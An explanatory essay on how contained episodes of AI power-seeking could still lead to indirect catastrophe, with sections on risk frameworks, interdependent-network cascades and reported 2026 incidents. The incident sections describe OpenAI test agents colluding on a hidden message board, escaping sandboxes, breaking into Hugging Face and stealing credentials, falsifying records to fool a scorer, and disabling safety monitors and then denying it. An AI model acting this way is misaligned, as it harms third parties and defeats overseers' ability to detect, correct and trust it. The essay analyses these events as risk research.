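# How contained episodes of AI power-seeking could still lead to catastrophe

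## Contained episodes and indirect catastrophe

AI safety researchers use the term "misaligned power-seeking" for an AI system gaining or keeping money, computers, access or influence in ways its designers did not intend. Nearly every goal becomes easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system with a faulty goal may gather resources at human expense and resist the people who try to take them back. Most writing on the subject is about what happens if those people fail. In a contained episode, they notice the behaviour, stop the system and take back most of what it gained, however much damage it has already done.

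An AI system's actions can keep causing harm after the system is stopped. A break-in at a power company might cause a blackout or lead a government to accuse the wrong country, and deleting the software would not fix either problem. An indirect catastrophe is one that results from the effects of an episode or people's reactions to it, without the AI system holding on to power. How likely that is remains an open question. An episode can also do good by exposing a flaw while there is still time to fix it.

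### Where a contained episode falls in the case for AI risk

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the case for concern as six premises. Each assumes that the earlier ones hold, and he attaches a probability to each and multiplies them. In plain words, by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (scientific research, say, or military strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans.
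2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build them so that they would never seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, with a high impact.
5. This power-seeking grows, in total, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
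6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ruins humanity's long-term prospects.

Carlsmith illustrates "high-impact" in his fourth premise as "say, collectively causing >$1 trillion dollars of damage", in 2021 dollars. This is the total across many systems, so no single episode has to reach it. For comparison, he cites losses of about $160 billion from Hurricane Katrina, about $770 billion from the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and about $16 trillion from Covid-19 in the United States alone, so the world has survived losses both below and above $1 trillion.

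If the fourth premise comes true and the fifth does not, AI systems have made damaging attempts to gain power and people have contained all of them, or at least enough of them. In Carlsmith's argument, this outcome counts as avoiding the catastrophe in question, even if one of the episodes led to a nuclear war, because misaligned power-seeking would not have scaled up to the disempowerment of humanity. This is a limit of scope rather than a mistake, since he says at the outset that he is examining one specific worry among many. An episode far below the trillion-dollar threshold could also matter, because the threshold measures the damage the systems do, and the size of a political or military reaction may bear little relation to that damage.

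Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. Some corrections are easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Others would be much harder, such as stopping a system that has hacked its way onto an unknown number of computers around the world and left copies of itself there. He finds it plausible that failures will become increasingly severe, with systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, and that people will still contain them. (By 2026, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, though the damage was far smaller than he had in mind.) He expects the worst incidents to bring product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans that would have seemed impossible beforehand.

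Correction in this sense depends only on who ends up with power, however much harm the correction does. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that people could destroy them all only by extreme measures such as shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. A government that did this would have corrected the failure completely, but it might also have cut off food and medicine for much of the world.

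He also notes that a misaligned system which has behaved well since its release might bid for power once other systems had disrupted civilisation enough to make the attempt worth the risk. A contained episode would then have helped cause an uncontained one, and the fifth premise would be true. This outcome falls outside the definition of an indirect catastrophe because an AI system ends up holding power.

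### Grades of lost control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the range between a thwarted theft and the end of human control into three grades. A Deviation causes some harm, but people can stop it easily and at little expense. The paper's examples are a coding system that deleted a database despite instructions to change nothing, and a shopping agent that made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

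The threshold between the first two grades is about $1.4 billion, which is $1 billion adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues took the original figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached that amount.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what researchers mean by loss of control, and found 40 scenarios that fitted the term. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Eight of the 12 fell in the Bounded grade, in which people eventually contain the disaster, and the other four ended in extinction. Twelve scenarios are weak evidence about the field, and extinction may be over-represented because, as Stix and colleagues point out, its economic cost is unusually easy to estimate.

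Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold falls well within the Bounded grade. His fifth premise matches the Strict grade less closely, because Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study as too uncertain. A world in which people survive but have no say over their future would satisfy his premise but has no clear place in their scheme.

They score each scenario on severity and persistence. Persistence covers both how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing further harm and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. An indirect catastrophe occurs when people can contain the system but cannot stop that process. Their chart cannot show such a case because they had no separate data on persistence and used one estimate of economic cost for both axes, which gives every scenario the same score on each.

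Stix and colleagues describe an AI system that escalates a military conflict until the two sides bomb each other. They class this scenario as Bounded because in most cases the consequences would eventually be containable, or at least confined to a region. That may be right for most wars, but the outcome depends on what the armies do next, and switching off the AI system does little to control that. They also accept that a scenario can cascade from one grade into another, which means that nobody can be sure of an episode's grade on the day the system goes offline.

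### What makes a catastrophe indirect

"Catastrophe" covers two different kinds of event. A global catastrophe kills or ruins a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. US law uses a similar concept for events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential catastrophe destroys the potential value of humanity's future, or drastically and permanently reduces it. Extinction is the obvious example, but permanent collapse or unending tyranny would also qualify.

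Philosophers disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys the options, including definitions based on lost potential and on lost expected value. If a steep fall in expected value is enough, a contained episode that made later ruin very likely could itself count as an existential catastrophe, before anything irreversible had happened. Under a definition based on lost potential, the episode would only have made a catastrophe more likely.

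The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" in *The Precipice* (2020). According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), he defines it as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might well recover from the war, but it could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to invent something worse. The *existential risk factor* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also gives the opposite term, "existential security factor", for anything that makes such a catastrophe less likely. A contained episode of AI power-seeking could be either.

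*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, published on the same site, puts the idea into symbols. If X is the catastrophe and Y the factor, then Pr(X|Y) > Pr(X), meaning the catastrophe is more probable given the factor than it is overall. It also points out that the inequality still holds with X and Y exchanged. The inequality therefore cannot show whether either one causes the other, or which. For example, reckless competition between AI developers might produce both more episodes and more international crises, and the episodes would then predict the crises without contributing to them.

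A catastrophe is an indirect result of an episode if it would have been less likely had the episode not occurred and the world been otherwise the same up to that point. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear war in some decade is 2% without the episode and 3% with it. If that decade were repeated many times with the episode, a third of the wars would be due to it. If a war did happen, no historian could tell whether it would have happened without the episode, so the argument has to depend on how an episode could lead to a war and how strong each step is.

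The comparison also removes the episode but not the flaw that caused it. Without the episode, the same kind of misaligned system would still be running, and people would have had one fewer warning. An episode can therefore make a war more likely next year and a successful AI takeover less likely ten years from now. An estimate of its net effect on risk has to include both.

### Earlier work on indirect risk

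The idea that AI could contribute to catastrophe without taking over is not new. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already in use, or close to it, can act as an existential risk factor through its effects on information security and on the balance of power between states, companies and citizens. The mere belief in an AI arms race, for instance, could make governments less willing to cooperate, weaken safety precautions and raise the chance of armed conflict. None of this requires AI with human-level abilities or a system that escapes or seizes anything, so there is no event to contain. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow a distinction from Zwetsloot and Dafoe between accidents, in which a system behaves in unexpected, harmful ways, and structural risks, which arise from the way a system changes its surroundings. A contained episode starts as an accident, but much of what could make it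 catastrophic is structural.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes between decisive existential catastrophes, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, and accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment have left institutions fragile when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

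Kasirzadeh describes a long erosion, whereas a contained episode is a single event with a beginning and an end. Such an episode could still be the trigger in a scenario like hers. Much of the outcome would then depend on the prior state of society, so an intrusion that is a nuisance in one decade might be a disaster in another. The 2040 scenario is not evidence that this would happen, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

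### Four links

Kasirzadeh analyses such collapses in stages: an initial disturbance, its spread through a network, a phase in which the effects reinforce each other, and a sudden change in the whole system. The routes from a contained episode to an indirect catastrophe are similar but leave more room for human decisions. The episode causes immediate damage, alarm, or both, which something then amplifies. The amplifier may be technical, such as a power grid in which one failure overloads the next part, or human, such as a cabinet, a stock market, or a rival laboratory. The final stage is a lasting outcome, which may be a catastrophe or a new risk factor, such as an arms race.

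In a hypothetical case, a freight company uses an AI system to book ships and pay port fees. The system begins to divert small sums to rent extra computing power, and to protect those payments it breaks into the network of a port on a disputed strait. The port's cranes stop for two days, and investigators find traces of the same intruder on computers at the neighboring naval base. The developer then traces the problem, deletes every copy of the system and recovers nearly all the money.

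But that same afternoon, the government has told the public that a neighbouring state was responsible. Withdrawing the charge would mean admitting that it put its fleet on alert against an innocent party, so it waits for more evidence. The neighbour sees the alert and sends out its own ships. Within a month both states have left the agreement that kept missiles out of the strait, and they do not rejoin it when the truth comes out.

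People switched the system off at the second link, but the chain of events continued to the fourth. The direct damage was two days of idle cranes and a little missing money, which would count as a Deviation under the $1.4 billion threshold. Whether the episode made a later war in the strait more likely depends on whether the agreement would have collapsed that year anyway. If so, the episode did little more than provide the occasion. If not, the last chance to break the chain came after the engineers had finished their work, and it depended on a minister being prepared to retract an accusation or an admiral across the water being willing to wait a day.

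## What the episodes of 2026 did and how they ended

During 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers on several occasions. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. As far as anyone has reported, no agent has stopped a port or put two navies on alert. The break-ins show how long developers took to notice them and how much they could put right afterwards.

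### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to store and share models and datasets. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

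OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find security flaws in software and use them. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to the internet or to other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

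Wijk and colleagues attribute much of what followed to the test, ExploitGym. Perhaps 30 to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the way the instructions require, and agents given one of these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started leaving messages where other agents could find them. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own test results, because the rest could learn from the outcome.

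Agents had also reached the public internet on 8 July. Two days later one of them found working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and it posted them on the board. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and involved about 700 agents. At its peak, more than nine in ten of the agents active on the board took part.

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator rights over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They copied credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private research data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. One agent drafted a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never went into any product.

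The attack then slowed without anyone at OpenAI intervening. By the morning of 12 July, many of the test runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the agents had found little in the break-in that would help them cheat. The agents might have continued if the runs had been longer. The modest harm is therefore weak evidence that people could have stopped a longer attack in time.

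### Detection and repair

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had had an intruder. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had accessed any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys and code left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator rights. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder (Simon Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) made the incident public on 21 July.

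Nine days therefore passed between the first entry and the discovery of who was behind it. Press accounts differ. Martin (2026) reports in the New York Times article *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face informed it "weeks later". OpenAI's dates are more credible because the company sets them out day by day and they fit Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July.

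Counting only nine days is generous to OpenAI, which had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other notes. Around 26 May, eight weeks before the company understood what had happened at Hugging Face, an internal team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

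A week later the agents crashed an internal service by overloading it. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They contained the episode on 5 July by taking the service offline, cancelling the agents' credentials and blocking the weaknesses they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a much larger episode began the next day, when agents were on the internet again. By its own account, OpenAI had not told the people in charge of incident response how the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

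The second clean-up was more thorough. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed 311 repositories they had used for messages. OpenAI began rebuilding the compromised systems from scratch and shut down work on the whole family of research models by 23 July. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. The models were on OpenAI's own machines and nobody was hiding them, so a search across other people's computers would presumably take much longer.

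Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to a California lawsuit described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Engineers can replace a stolen password or rebuild a server, but private data stays exposed once someone has copied it. The agents had moved some of Hugging Face's private data through public pages, where other people could also have downloaded it.

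### Whether this was power-seeking

The July attack counts as misaligned power-seeking. OpenAI itself describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dispute is over how much we can learn from the episode about AI systems that might try to take power and keep it.

There are good reasons not to read too much into the episode. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents had searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. The usual explanation when Carreira spoke was that they were looking for the answers to their test. But they had worked out within hours how to produce those answers, and their written reasoning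 shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating.

The same concern led some agents to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, all of them small trials, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer, and the investigators saw no agent do it to fool people. An agent that wrecks its own test run to help the others also does not look much like one determined to survive.

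*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against this reading. It acknowledges that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual guardrails, that the company may have set up the test badly, and that AI systems have cheated on tests for years. But it maintains that calling the event anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway, which supports the essay's view.

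The theoretical argument for AI risk also does not require an AI to value power for its own sake. The episode is good evidence for this part of the argument, because hundreds of agents joined a break-in that gained administrator rights at another company, all for an aim as trivial as a passing grade. It is much weaker evidence that the agents would have fought to keep that access, since most of them dropped the attack when it stopped being useful or their time ran out.

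The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and the investigators could not question the main model. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In a post published before the investigators' report, METR had called for deeper inquiries that would cover willingness to cause worse harm. The Decoder reports that such inquiries could take weeks or months.

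The agents' motive matters less for indirect harm than it might seem to. In the first days, Hugging Face's engineers had no access to the agents' reasoning. They saw stolen credentials and someone sending commands to their servers, much as they would have in an attack by criminals or a foreign intelligence service.

### Other episodes

Anthropic and Meta have found that their systems, like OpenAI's, broke into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

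OpenAI reviewed its records and kept finding more cases. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company still ranks the July attack as the most severe it has found, and others were much milder. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists agents that used exposed passwords or got around access controls, and what OpenAI calls "agent spam", meaning unwanted posts on other people's websites that the owners may have to clean up. By 26 September the company had warned more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

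Some of the sites belonged to governments. OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had dealt with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). That could mean anything from a strange visit to a public web page to a break-in. An allegation involving Australia looks more serious. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Infobae describes an allegation about a foreign government's health databases, which is probably the same one.

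More episodes followed the July clean-up. On 20 September an agent got out during a training run, and OpenAI briefly paused work on its most capable models. In October two agents doing internal coding jobs disabled or removed tools meant to catch misbehaviour, and one then denied it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. OpenAI does not know whether the agents were evading the monitors or following other instructions too eagerly.

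### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. It was the first case a US state had brought over these attacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The state alleges that OpenAI broke unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its work, and that the company's testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community at large.

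California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly disclosed only a minority of those cases. Infobae puts the number disclosed at 27, and *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (Focal News, 2026) puts it at 28. The state also claims that the agents broke into city, state and federal agencies, schools and small businesses.

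OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He pointed to the technical reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and said it takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

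IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. One "loss of control" might be an agent leaving a note for another agent, and another might be the whole Hugging Face affair. Even if the number is right, it is a poor guide to whether OpenAI's systems behave worse than its rivals', because a company that looks harder for such cases will find more of them. It better indicates how much an outsider would have missed by relying on public disclosures.

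Parts of the complaint match OpenAI's account, including the alert on 27 June and the decision to carry on. But according to Infobae, California counted 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 16 July, a longer period than the three days in OpenAI's report. The state may be including preparations for the attack and its aftermath.

### Small losses, slow warnings

Even on a generous estimate, the damage was far below Carlsmith's figure of $1 trillion. Suppose that each of 100 organisations lost $1 million, which is far too much for a website that had to delete a few stray posts. The total would be $100 million, which is one ten-thousandth of Carlsmith's figure and about 7% of the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues move a case out of their lowest grade. The cost of OpenAI's own repairs would add to the total but would hardly make up the difference.

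The damage was small partly because the agents were not trying to cause any. They had administrator rights over several groups of servers and could probably have deleted a great deal, but that would not have helped them pass a test. With the same access, agents that were clumsier or had a different task might have done much more damage to Hugging Face.

The delay in disclosure is more worrying. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six earlier cases of misbehaviour and a new policy for reporting them. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates when the company discovered several of these cases. The table lists three of them alongside the Hugging Face attack and the message board that an internal team saw in May, which OpenAI described at a security conference on 5 August.

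| What OpenAI found | Found | Made public | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model using someone's exposed access key without permission | 25 May | 16 September | 114 |
| Agents using a message board and reaching the internet during training | about 26 May | 5 August | about 71 |
| Models writing notes to themselves to hide mistakes from users | 9 July | 16 September | 69 |
| Its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | 21 July | 1 |
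| An unreleased model adding unrelated instructions to its summaries | 9 August | 16 September | 38 |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within a day, but the victim had already announced the break-in and would probably have traced it before long. OpenAI took between five and sixteen weeks to disclose the cases that only it knew about. Severity explains only part of this difference. A faked note is less urgent than a break-in, but the message board in May was an early form of the one that agents used to organise the July attack. CNA reports that companies across the industry often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only once outside researchers had found them.

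Governments also had to wait for information. The Australian access allegedly took place in June and the contacts with US government sites in the summer, but OpenAI made no public statement about the American sites until 25 September. It may have sent private warnings sooner. The company was notifying affected organisations in stages, starting with those whose security its models might have bypassed or whose services they might have disrupted. An agency that found an intruder in its records in July could have spent weeks investigating without knowing that an AI company's test was a possible explanation.

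The traces also did not always lead straight back to OpenAI. During the July attack, the agents stored stolen credentials in a user's account on another online service, whose name OpenAI has withheld. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and sent some of their commands to Hugging Face through it. Anyone tracing those commands back from Hugging Face would first have reached Modal's customer, who had nothing to do with the attack.

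## Cascading failures in linked infrastructure

The harm an intruder does depends partly on what relies on the machines it reaches. Losing Hugging Face for a week would have inconvenienced many programmers, but losing a region's main telephone exchange or electricity substation for that long would be far worse, because water pumps, card payments and hospitals depend on them. The crews who repair the substation may also need the telephones. Engineers call it a cascading failure when one part fails and the parts that depend on it fail as a result.

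An AI system could start a cascading failure unintentionally. In early July, OpenAI's agents crashed one of the company's internal services just by overloading it. Agents looking for spare computing power could do the same to a service that the public relies on.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and those computers need electricity, so a fault in either network can travel to the other and back. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) calculates how much damage two such networks can withstand. *Nature* published a version the following year.

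Their model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node has links to random other nodes in its own network and depends on one partner in the other network. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some of the nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The gaps break A into pieces. Only nodes in the largest piece keep working, so the others fail too.
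3. Their partners in B fail, B breaks into pieces, and every node outside B's largest piece fails.
4. The partners of those nodes in A fail, and the process repeats until nothing more breaks off.

Let p be the share of nodes that escape the first failure, k the average number of links per node, and S the share of nodes still working at the end. For a single random network,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

and for two coupled networks with the same average number of links,

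S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The term e^(−kS) is the chance that a node has no link to the surviving piece. A node keeps working only if it escapes the first failure and has at least one such link. In the coupled pair, its partner must also have a link to the surviving piece of the other network, so the bracket is squared.

S = 0 always solves both equations, since a network that has collapsed completely stays collapsed. The networks survive only if there is also a larger solution. For a single network, the larger solution shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls to 1/k. For the coupled pair, it shrinks only to S = 1.2564/k, at p = 2.4554/k, and then disappears. Below that value of p, zero is the only solution, so both networks collapse completely.

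With four links per node, the single network holds together until it has lost 75% of its nodes, while the coupled pair collapses after losing 38.6%. Solving the two equations for several levels of damage shows how differently the two systems fail.

| Nodes lost at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
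| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The pair looks only a little weaker than the single network until it is close to collapse, when one more percentage point of damage destroys it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of later work, also describes how isolated networks decline gradually while coupled ones collapse abruptly.

The collapse can also be delayed. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) describes simulations of two networks with 128,000 nodes each, damaged to just past the threshold. After the first losses, little more failed for many rounds, and then the whole system collapsed. An operator watching those middle rounds might well have thought the cascade was ending.

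Some networks, including the internet, have a few hubs with very many links and many nodes with few. A single network of this kind is very resistant to random failures, because most hit unimportant nodes. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that when two networks are coupled, a more unequal spread of links makes the pair easier to destroy, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

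All these results assume that every node needs a partner to function. In practice, a communications server may have its own generator and keep running when the local power station fails. Havlin and colleagues report that if enough nodes are independent in this way, the abrupt collapse turns back into a gradual decline.

The difference can be large. With 2.5 links per node and full coupling, the formula predicts collapse after less than 2% of nodes are lost. In one simulation, 70% of the nodes in one network and 60% in the other needed a partner, and the pair withstood the loss of about a quarter of its nodes before collapsing abruptly. In another, the shares were 20% and 75%, and the pair withstood the loss of about 40% of its nodes and declined gradually.

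The model leaves out nearly everything engineers do during a blackout, such as repairing nodes, disconnecting a region to save the rest, or misreading a screen. It also leaves out load. When a real power line fails, its current moves to other lines, which may overheat and fail even though they are still connected. The model's first failures are random, whereas an intruder could choose its targets. Repair makes real systems tougher than the model, while overloads and deliberate targeting make them more fragile, so nobody should treat 39% as the safety margin of an actual grid. The model does show that two networks can look healthy when examined separately and still be close to failing together.

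### Italy, 2003

Havlin and colleagues cite Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003 as motivation and simulate a cascade on maps of the real Italian power and communication networks. In the simulation, one power station fails and four servers lose their electricity. Three more servers then lose their connection, and more power stations shut down, until more than half of the system is out.

The real blackout began shortly after 3 a.m., when a heavily loaded line in the Swiss Alps came too close to a tree and cut out. Its current shifted to other lines, and operators did not reduce the load enough in the time they had. A second Swiss line failed about 24 minutes later, and the remaining connections to Italy tripped within seconds. Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity that night, and its grid collapsed in less than three minutes, cutting power to about 56 million people. Power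 returned to much of the north within hours, but not to Sicily until the evening.

The European grid operators who investigated the blackout blamed the overloaded lines, the slow response and poorly trimmed trees. They did not find that a loop between power stations and servers had caused it. The Italian blackout is therefore better evidence for the role of load and human operators, which the model omits, than for the model's own mechanism.

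Spain and Portugal suffered a comparable blackout on 28 April 2025. Most people had electricity again within about 16 hours, and Spain's main employers' federation estimated the country's losses at €1.6 billion.

### Software that everyone uses

The worst computer failures of the past decade spread because large numbers of organisations had installed the same software, a simpler mechanism than a chain of dependent networks.

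On 27 June 2017, attackers hid a destructive program called NotPetya in an update to accounting software that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. The United States and Britain later identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence. NotPetya copied itself between computers, using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, and scrambled their disks beyond recovery. It spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies to their networks in other countries. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

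The Danish shipping company Maersk was not NotPetya's target, but it lost nearly its whole network, and lorries queued outside ports where staff could no longer tell what was in the containers. The company put its losses at up to $300 million. Its chairman said it reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. It recovered that fast partly because one server in Ghana still held a clean copy of the records that control who may log in to what. A local power cut had taken that server offline before NotPetya arrived.

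On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows. About 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start properly to receive a correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Airlines, hospitals and broadcasters all lost systems. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the largest American firms, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

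Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. In the random model, losing that many would do little damage. The actual damage was so great because many large organisations use CrowdStrike and the machines failed at the same time. Most machines were working again within about a week. Delta Air Lines took around five days to recover and cancelled some 7,000 flights, mainly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with where its crews were.

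An AI system that gained access to one widely used supplier might do comparable harm without directly accessing its customers' systems. The agents in the July attack had roughly this kind of access at Hugging Face, where developers around the world download files.

### The outages of November 2026

The failure that stopped air traffic across the United States on 13 November 2026 began with routine maintenance. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) telecommunications network, was replacing an old copper connection at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the work seemed to trigger trouble at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Older machines on the network began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four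 to five seconds and became unstable. The problem reached 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, and several that handle approaches and departures.

The FAA halted take-offs at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers brought them down safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. L3Harris stabilized the network by blocking traffic from the two sites, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

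The network interruption lasted less than five hours, but it disrupted airline schedules for about two days. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that Friday, not all of them because of the ground stop. By Saturday afternoon airlines had cancelled more than 5,300 further flights, and the head of the FAA did not expect normal schedules until late on Sunday, according to Head Topics' *FAA Ground Stop Caused by L3Harris Router Installation Error* (2026).

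Khaleej Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights, a total that probably covers the whole weekend. It also reports that the new routers were replacing models made in 2001 and due for retirement in 2006. On 16 November investigators still did not know why the installation had caused the overload. The routers' manufacturer said its device had worked exactly as intended, and contractors had done the same job thousands of times without trouble. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack.

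Three other large outages came within days of this one. Outlook India reports a separate cause for each:

- Microsoft's email and meeting services began to fail on 12 November. A defect had sat unnoticed in the company's networking software for months, until a change to the network increased traffic at a time when fewer servers were available.
- On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments between its customers and those of other banks.
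- The same day, United Airlines held its departures for about an hour and 40 minutes after trouble with a system that calculates an aircraft's final weight.

Microsoft ruled out cyber activity and AI agents. A cabinet secretary passed on a theory that AI was overwhelming old systems, but no investigation has supported it. The evidence so far suggests that the four large failures in five days were a coincidence and that nothing spread from one to the next, although they look like a cascade from the outside.

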